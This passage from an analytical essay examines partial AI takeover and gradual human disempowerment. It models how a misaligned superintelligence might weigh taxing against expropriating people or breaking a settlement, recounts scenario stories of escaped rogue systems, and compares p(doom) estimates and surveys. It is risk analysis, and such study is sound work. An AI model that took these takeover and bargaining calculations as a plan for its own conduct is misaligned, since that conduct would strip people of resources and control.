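Using one of these to correct another may create a new problem. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would solve the economic problem, but people would then depend on the government for money while the government no longer depended on them for taxes. Kulveit and colleagues suggest partial remedies, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and AI delegates that argue for individual people, but they also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

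All of this could happen with obedient AIs. Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment doesn't count power that people freely hand over as a loss of control, so alignment could be "solved" in his sense while people ended up with very little influence. The aligned share would stay at 100% if one counted systems that follow their instructions, but it would fall if one counted only the resources whose use people themselves decide.

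### Can people be richer and disempowered?

"Disempowerment" can sound vague because people can get richer even as their share of income falls. If the economy grows 100-fold while people's share of it drops from 100% to 5%, they are five times as rich as before, and it isn't obvious that they have suffered a catastrophe.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* from *absolute* disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich but lose influence over what the economy produces and how the state behaves. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence in modern states. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could become absolute. If people's incomes rise fivefold but AI companies bid up the price of land and energy tenfold, people can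 afford only half as much of either as before.

The distinction addresses the objection that the term has no clear meaning, but it doesn't settle how bad the relative case would be. Kulveit and colleagues call that case an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's life gets worse. Their judgement is convincing if the value of the future grows with the resources people direct, but much less so if a comfortable life on one planet is nearly as good as directing far more.

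Measuring the process is also difficult. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of laws. But they admit that researchers lack an outside standard for many of these measures, and they don't specify when people would have lost too much influence to recover it.

### Do many slightly aligned systems average out?

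A more hopeful argument is that the faults of many AI systems might cancel out. Suppose every system cares a little about people and a great deal about some project of its own. A world run by one such system would probably go badly. But if thousands of them share power and their projects have nothing in common, concern for people is the only aim they all support.

Let *a* be the strength of each system's concern for people, compared with other aims of strength 1. Let *N* be the number of systems and *r* the correlation between their other aims. The match between their average aim and human interests is then

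*a* / √(*a*² + *r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*)

where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The table assumes that *a* is 0.1.

| Number of systems | Match if other aims are independent | Match if their correlation is 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.995 | 0.45 |

If 10,000 barely aligned systems have independent aims, the average of those aims is almost perfectly aligned. But a correlation of only 0.04 between their aims keeps the match below one half however many systems there are, and the shared base models discussed earlier give reasons to expect a higher correlation. The argument also assumes that the systems lean towards people, because if *a* is zero, averaging leaves nothing that favours people.

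Even if the systems have independent aims, they need a way to turn the average of those aims into a decision. Suppose 100 systems have one unit of resources each. Every system values a unit spent on human welfare at 0.1, a unit spent on its own project at 1, and a unit spent on another system's project at 0. If they all spend their units on human welfare, each gets a benefit of 10. If they all spend them on their own projects, each gets only 1. But a system that funds its own project while the other 99 fund human welfare gets 10.9, so each has an incentive to do this. Human welfare is a public good for these systems, and without a binding agreement it may get nothing. Such an agreement might come from an effective government or from the systems' own skill at bargaining, but misaligned systems could use the same skill to make a deal that leaves people out.

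### When would a superintelligence take only part?

If misaligned systems are strong enough to take what they want, people's share depends on what those systems gain by leaving them something. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) applies the economics of bandits and autocrats to this question. In his model, people own zinc, and an AI that doesn't care about human welfare at all wants it for making paperclips.

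If people can punish theft, and punishing it costs them less than putting up with it, the AI buys the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move part of their production to a rival that takes less. If they can't leave, the AI still has to consider that people who lose everything will produce less in future. In the last two cases, it compares taking everything now with taking a limited amount each period. Let *S* be what it gets by taking everything once, *s* what it gets in each later period after doing so, and *T* what it gets in each period from a limited tax. The number *δ*, between 0 and 1, is the value it places on a gain next period compared with the same gain now. Taxing is at least as good for the AI if

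*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*)

Suppose an AI can either take 100 units once and 10 in every later period, or tax people 40 units every period. It prefers the tax if its discount factor *δ* is above about 0.67. Thompson expects a digital system to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon, as in the early attacks discussed above, would have good reason to be impatient.

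Thompson thinks people might get by even if the AI gets only one chance to steal. They could produce just enough to live on until it pays them in advance, because it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. The AI would pay if it valued the zinc enough, despite the delay, to prefer this deal to leaving people alone. Everyone would have to refuse to produce more until they were paid, since anyone with a surplus would be worth robbing.

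He concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. But this depends on human work remaining valuable to the AI. Suppose the AI could clear people off their land and install machines that earned it 60 units a period, rather than the 40 it gets in tax. Taking everything would then be better for the AI at any level of patience, and a more patient AI would gain more.

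Thompson answers that a superintelligence would have better uses for its processing power than mining zinc, so it would leave such work to people. Yudkowsky's comparison with horses, from the last section, applies here too. Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, but they would need to have something it wanted.

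Thompson accepts that such an AI might enslave people, but argues that it would still feed them, educate them and give them medical care if that increased their output. Under the success-or-failure framing, this is plainly a takeover. The share framing could count whatever the AI left people after tax as their share, although they would keep it only as long as this was profitable for the AI.

### The terms of a settlement

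People might do better by negotiating before an AI is that strong. War is wasteful, so both sides can gain by agreeing on a division close to the one they would expect after fighting. Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning a war for everything, *c* the cost of the war to the AI and *h* its cost to people, both as fractions of everything. The AI will accept any deal that leaves people with no more than

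1 − *p* + *c*

and people will accept any deal that leaves them with at least 1 − *p* − *h*. If the AI has a 95% chance of winning and the war would cost it 3% and people 5%, people can hope to keep between nothing and 8%. If the AI is certain to win at a cost of 0.01%, they can keep at most 0.01%.

A hundredth of a percent of all reachable galaxies would be vast, but the same fraction of the Earth could not support today's population. Even at the population density of Bangladesh, housing everyone would take about 4% of the Earth's land, and farms use about a third of it. An AI trying to expand quickly would also value the Earth's resources most in the early years, when people couldn't yet live anywhere else. So a deal could be rational for both sides and still leave most people much worse off than they are now.

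Rational opponents fight anyway for three common reasons. One is that they can't divide what they want, which seems unlikely to be a serious problem here, since land, energy and compute can all be divided. Another is that they misjudge each other's strength. The AI could demonstrate what it can do, but the demonstration might cause harm or give up the advantage of surprise.

The third reason is that neither side can trust the other to keep its word, and this looks like the hardest to overcome. If an AI has an even chance of winning a war today, it might agree to an equal division. If its chance rises to 95% a few years later and it would still lose only 3% by going to war, it would do better by fighting than by keeping any deal that gave people more than 8%. People might try to build a device to destroy valuable resources if the AI broke the agreement, but they would have to keep it working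 against an increasingly capable opponent. Courts, or other powerful AI systems with an interest in enforcing agreements, could make a settlement more durable, so a settlement is more plausible in a multipolar world than with a single dominant AI.

Scenario writers have imagined several such deals. In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, misaligned American and Chinese systems make a deal with each other and later kill nearly everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, an aligned American system makes a deal with a misaligned Chinese one. In a variant called the rogue replication scenario, the United States and China build an aligned superintelligence together, while a misaligned system called Agent-4 escapes, gains control of the other rogue systems and becomes part of the superintelligence that ends up in charge. These stories show that a deal can leave out most of the people it affects, though they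 are not evidence that any such deal is likely. In the slowdown ending, a small committee controls the aligned American system, so the aligned share could be large while nearly everyone still depended on how the committee chose to use it.

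## How should risk estimates be stated if success can be partial?

Many people who worry about AI state their *p(doom)*, the probability they give to a very bad outcome, but they often have different outcomes in mind. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said on a podcast that his p(doom) was about 12% and that he saw at least a 9% chance of human extinction by 2050. Someone who disagreed with him put these at 60% and 10%. Their p(doom)s differ by a factor of five, yet they nearly agree about extinction by 2050. In most of the futures that the second person calls doom, humanity either goes extinct after 2050 or survives.

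### One person's numbers

In 2023, Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover, a 20% chance that most humans would die and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future. The last two figures cover the first ten years after AI makes human labour obsolete. He thought nearly all the risk of takeover fell in those years too. The three events overlap, but his figures can be split into parts that don't:

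| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover, and most people die | 11% |
| AI takeover, and most people survive | 11% |
| No takeover, but most people die, for example in a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, for example with a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| Total | 46% |

The first two rows make up the 22%, and the first and third make up the 20%. Adding 22 and 20 would count the first row twice.

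Only a takeover has to mean a low aligned share. If a war killed most people and the survivors kept control of their AI systems, those systems and their principals could still steer everything. The same is true of a dystopia that people run with obedient AI. The aligned share could therefore be close to 100% in outcomes that make up 24 of the 46 percentage points in Christiano's p(doom), so readers can't work out his expected share from that total.

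He told readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", since he might say 33% one day and 66% another. The numbers also depend on how hard people try to prevent a takeover. His 22% estimate allows for realistic efforts, and consists of 15% for takeover by AI systems that humans build and 7% for takeover by AI that those systems build. If nobody made any effort, he would raise the 15% to about 50%, though he admitted that "no effort" is hard to define.

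Christiano's warnings had become more urgent by 2026. In September, he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, but he gave no probability. He still distinguished loss of control from death. Mint's *OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI could ‘kill’ most people* reports that he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and that most people "could" die if that happens.

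In November, Christiano put the chance of AI takeover at roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). This estimate is more comparable to his earlier 50%, which also assumed that nobody would be careful, than to his 22%. He now considers the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policies, but gives no figure for that case.

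The clearest change is in timing, which a p(doom) with no date might not reflect. Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI* reports that a member of OpenAI's leadership sees a high risk of takeover within three years. thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) adds a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. That figure is the chance that such AI will exist, not the chance of an overthrow.

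### Where other estimates draw the line

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) broke the danger into six steps and estimated the chance of each by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Chance of this step | Chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and understands how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
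| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

He rounded the result to 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. Even in 2021, his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

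Partial outcomes fall between the fourth and fifth steps, where the probability drops from 13.5% to 5.4%. That leaves an 8.1% chance that misaligned systems do enormous damage without disempowering nearly everyone. This could include cases where people shut the systems down within a month and cases where the systems keep a third of the world economy for good. Carlsmith mentions that people could end up sharing power with misaligned AI, but he doesn't analyse such cases in depth. He suspects they would already be dire and might not be stable.

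Cappelen and colleagues count different outcomes toward the risk: extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They don't count outcomes in which AI systems hold political control but leave people a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

They estimate the chance of doom by multiplying the chances that each of humanity's four protections fails. If each protection has a 50% chance of holding once the others have failed, the chance of doom is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The chance of doom rises to 66% if each has only a 10% chance of holding, and falls to 0.01% if each has a 90% chance. They think a figure below 5% would require unreasonable confidence in the protections.

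That 5% looks like Carlsmith's original estimate but covers thousands of years instead of about fifty and includes terrorists using AI to destroy humanity. The next table shows which outcomes each definition counts.

| Outcome | Christiano: takeover | Christiano: irreversibly damaged future | Carlsmith | Cappelen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takes power and kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
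| Misaligned AI rules, but people live freely and comfortably | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly | No |
| Terrorists use AI to kill everyone | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A dictator rules forever through loyal AI | No | Yes | No | No |
| Misaligned AI permanently holds 30% of resources | Probably not | Unclear | No | No |

Under most of these definitions, the 70/30 world counts as avoiding doom, just like a world where aligned systems and people hold everything, so estimates that use them don't distinguish between the two.

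*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, and calls for a separate argument for each. A disaster that kills millions doesn't show that AI could kill everyone, since people live in many different places and some might adapt. Humanity could also survive but be permanently disempowered.

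### What surveys ask

For the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them estimated how likely progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

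AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. The median for the general question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Among the 1,489 people who answered any of three versions of the question, 51% gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

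These answers predate the incidents of 2026, and the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies. The question also combines death with disempowerment, so an answer of 10% could mean a 10% chance that AI kills everyone or a 10% chance that it rules a comfortable population. Someone who expects a lasting 70/30 division of resources would have to decide whether losing 30% is "severe".

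Wording can change survey answers a great deal. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists wording effects among the limitations of expert surveys.

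AI Impacts has also asked survey respondents how good or bad very capable AI will be for humans, with outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", which allows for a middling future. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of this group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave extremely good ones at least a 5% chance. This format is closer to a forecast of shares than a single p(doom) is, but it measures how well people fare, and they could fare well under an AI that leaves them almost no control.

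Other surveys use quite different events:

- In 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked how likely the future was to be worth "drastically less" than it could have been. Someone who values resources proportionally might say yes to a future in which people keep a tenth of them, while someone who wants only one flourishing planet would say no.
- *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome are more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses by 2030. With business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of reaching that level. Carlsmith puts the cost of Hurricane Katrina at about $160 billion, so a catastrophe of this kind could cost less than one storm.
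- The Forecasting Research Institute asks a panel of experts how large AI's effects will be. Its median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, which says nothing about who will control it.

The audience at a public Harvard event gave a mean estimate of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, three times the researchers' 2023 figure. Its members had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and the organisers had added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" to the question. Some may have taken this to mean that nobody would slow AI down, which would make their answers closer to Christiano's 50% than to his 22%.

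Several researchers at AI companies give estimates for the narrowest event, human extinction. Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the risk at more than 10% within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, estimates about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimates at least 10%, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Any of them could have a much higher p(doom) in Christiano's broadest sense.

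### Two forecasts with the same average

Suppose two forecasters each expect, on average, that aligned systems and people will steer 50% of the world's AI compute in 2050. One thinks the share will most likely be near 0% or 100%, perhaps because developers tend to fail together or because whichever side wins takes all the compute. The other thinks it will most likely be near 50%, as it would be if developers' failures were mostly independent and no side could defeat the other.

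If *s* is the aligned share, the relative likelihood of each value could be

1 / (π√(*s*(1 − *s*)))

for the first forecaster and

6*s*(1 − *s*)

for the second. Statisticians call these distributions Beta(0.5, 0.5) and Beta(2, 2). The first is U-shaped and the second has a hump in the middle. The chance that the share is below some level *x* is (2/π) arcsin √*x* for the U-shaped forecast and 3*x*² − 2*x*³ for the humped one.

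| "Doom" means an aligned share below | U-shaped forecast | Humped forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 20% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 80% | 97% |

If doom means a share below 10%, the first forecaster looks about seven times as worried as the second. If it means a share below half, they seem to agree. If it means a share below 90%, the second forecaster looks more pessimistic. None of these p(doom)s is wrong, but reporting one without its threshold would tell readers very little.

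A p(doom) also leaves the expected share almost open. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance of a share below 10%. In the other 80% of cases, the share could be barely above 10% or it could be 100%. The expected share could therefore be as low as

0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%

or nearly as high as

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1 = 82%

The expected share also doesn't determine the chance of a very low share. If the expected share is 50%, the chance of a share below 10% could be anywhere from zero to almost 56%, so a useful report needs to include both numbers.

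### What to report

The first forecaster could publish her view like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Resource | AI compute worldwide |
| Date | 1 January 2050 |
| Owners | 30% chance that one company or government controls most of the aligned part |
| Assumed effort | Companies and governments respond about as they do to other serious risks |
| Share below 10% | 20% |
| Share between 10% and 90% | 60% |
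| Share above 90% | 20% |
| Expected share | 50% |
| Most people die because of AI before that date | 8% |

She names the resource because people could control most of the world's production but few of its weapons. The date lets readers distinguish a danger within three years from one within a century. The line about owners distinguishes a world with one ruler from one with a billion free households, and the line about effort keeps readers from confusing Christiano's 22% with his 50%. Deaths need their own line because people might survive a takeover, or might die even if no takeover happens.

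The 10% threshold is arbitrary. Someone who mainly wants to know whether people will keep the Earth should base the estimate on a resource on Earth, such as land, because the whole planet is a tiny fraction of the resources a spacefaring AI could reach.

Readers can also check such a report for mistakes. If the probabilities for the three ranges are 20%, 60% and 20%, the expected share must be between 24% and 76%. If another forecaster gave 70%, 20% and 10% but claimed an expected share of 60%, there would be a mistake, because the expected share could be at most 35% with those probabilities.

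No researcher or forecasting group seems to publish forecasts of the aligned share of the world's resources. EleutherAI's model comes close, but it covers only the labour used to develop AI. MacAskill estimates that a surviving humanity would achieve 5 to 10% of the best possible future, but that is a fraction of value, not of resources.

### What this costs

A yes-or-no question, such as whether a treaty exists or a company has collapsed, is usually easier to settle than the size of a share, which somebody has to measure. As the first section showed, a stricter rule for classifying systems could lower the measured share from 70% to 40%. This would change the answer if doom meant a share below half, but not if the estimate used the three ranges above, since both figures fall in the middle one. Wide ranges can therefore be settled with much of the ease of a yes-or-no question.

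Some yes-or-no events are hard to settle too. Carlsmith says his premises aren't precise enough for a prediction market, and after human extinction nobody would be left to check the forecast.

Journalists already misreport simple estimates. IFLScience called the 5% median from the 2023 survey a mean, although the mean was more than three times as high. The summary above the Los Angeles Times article says that AI might wipe out humanity "this decade", while the text says "within the next decade", which could end several years later. A report with nine lines would allow more such mistakes. A forecaster who wants to be quoted could start with one sentence, such as "I see a 20% chance that people and aligned systems will steer less than a tenth of the world's AI compute in 2050", and put the rest below it.

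Reporting more numbers can also imply more knowledge than anyone has. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that people should examine how disaster could happen and the assumptions behind seemingly precise claims about it. This is a fair objection to a share reported to the nearest percentage point, and it applies equally to a p(doom) given on its own.

One way to show ignorance is to leave some probability unassigned. A person who replied to Christiano in 2023 gave 31% to doom, 36% to a fine outcome and 33% to outcomes that fit none of the categories. If the forecaster in the example also left 33% unassigned and kept an expected share of 50% for the rest, her overall expected share could be anywhere from about 34% to 67%.

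### What it adds

People can learn more from the result when a forecast uses ranges. The *Brier score*, a common measure of accuracy, adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, counting 1 for the range that occurred and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. If the aligned share turns out to be 60%, the U-shaped forecast scores about 0.24 and the humped one about 0.005. If it turns out to be 2%, they score about 1.04 and 1.83. If the only question had been whether the share would be below half, both forecasters would have said 50% and received the same score whatever happened.

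The ranges and the expected share can also show kinds of progress that p(doom) misses. Suppose the share has a 20% chance of being 0, a 60% chance of being 30%, and a 20% chance of being 100%. The expected share is 38%. Better audits might raise the middle share from 30% to 60% without changing the probabilities. The expected share would then rise to 56%, but if doom means a share below 10%, p(doom) would stay at 20% and the audits would look useless.

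An international agreement might instead cut the chance of a zero share from 20% to 2% and make complete success 18 percentage points more likely. The expected share would again rise to 56%, so a government that looked only at this figure would rate the audits and the agreement equally. A government that mainly feared losing everything would choose the agreement.
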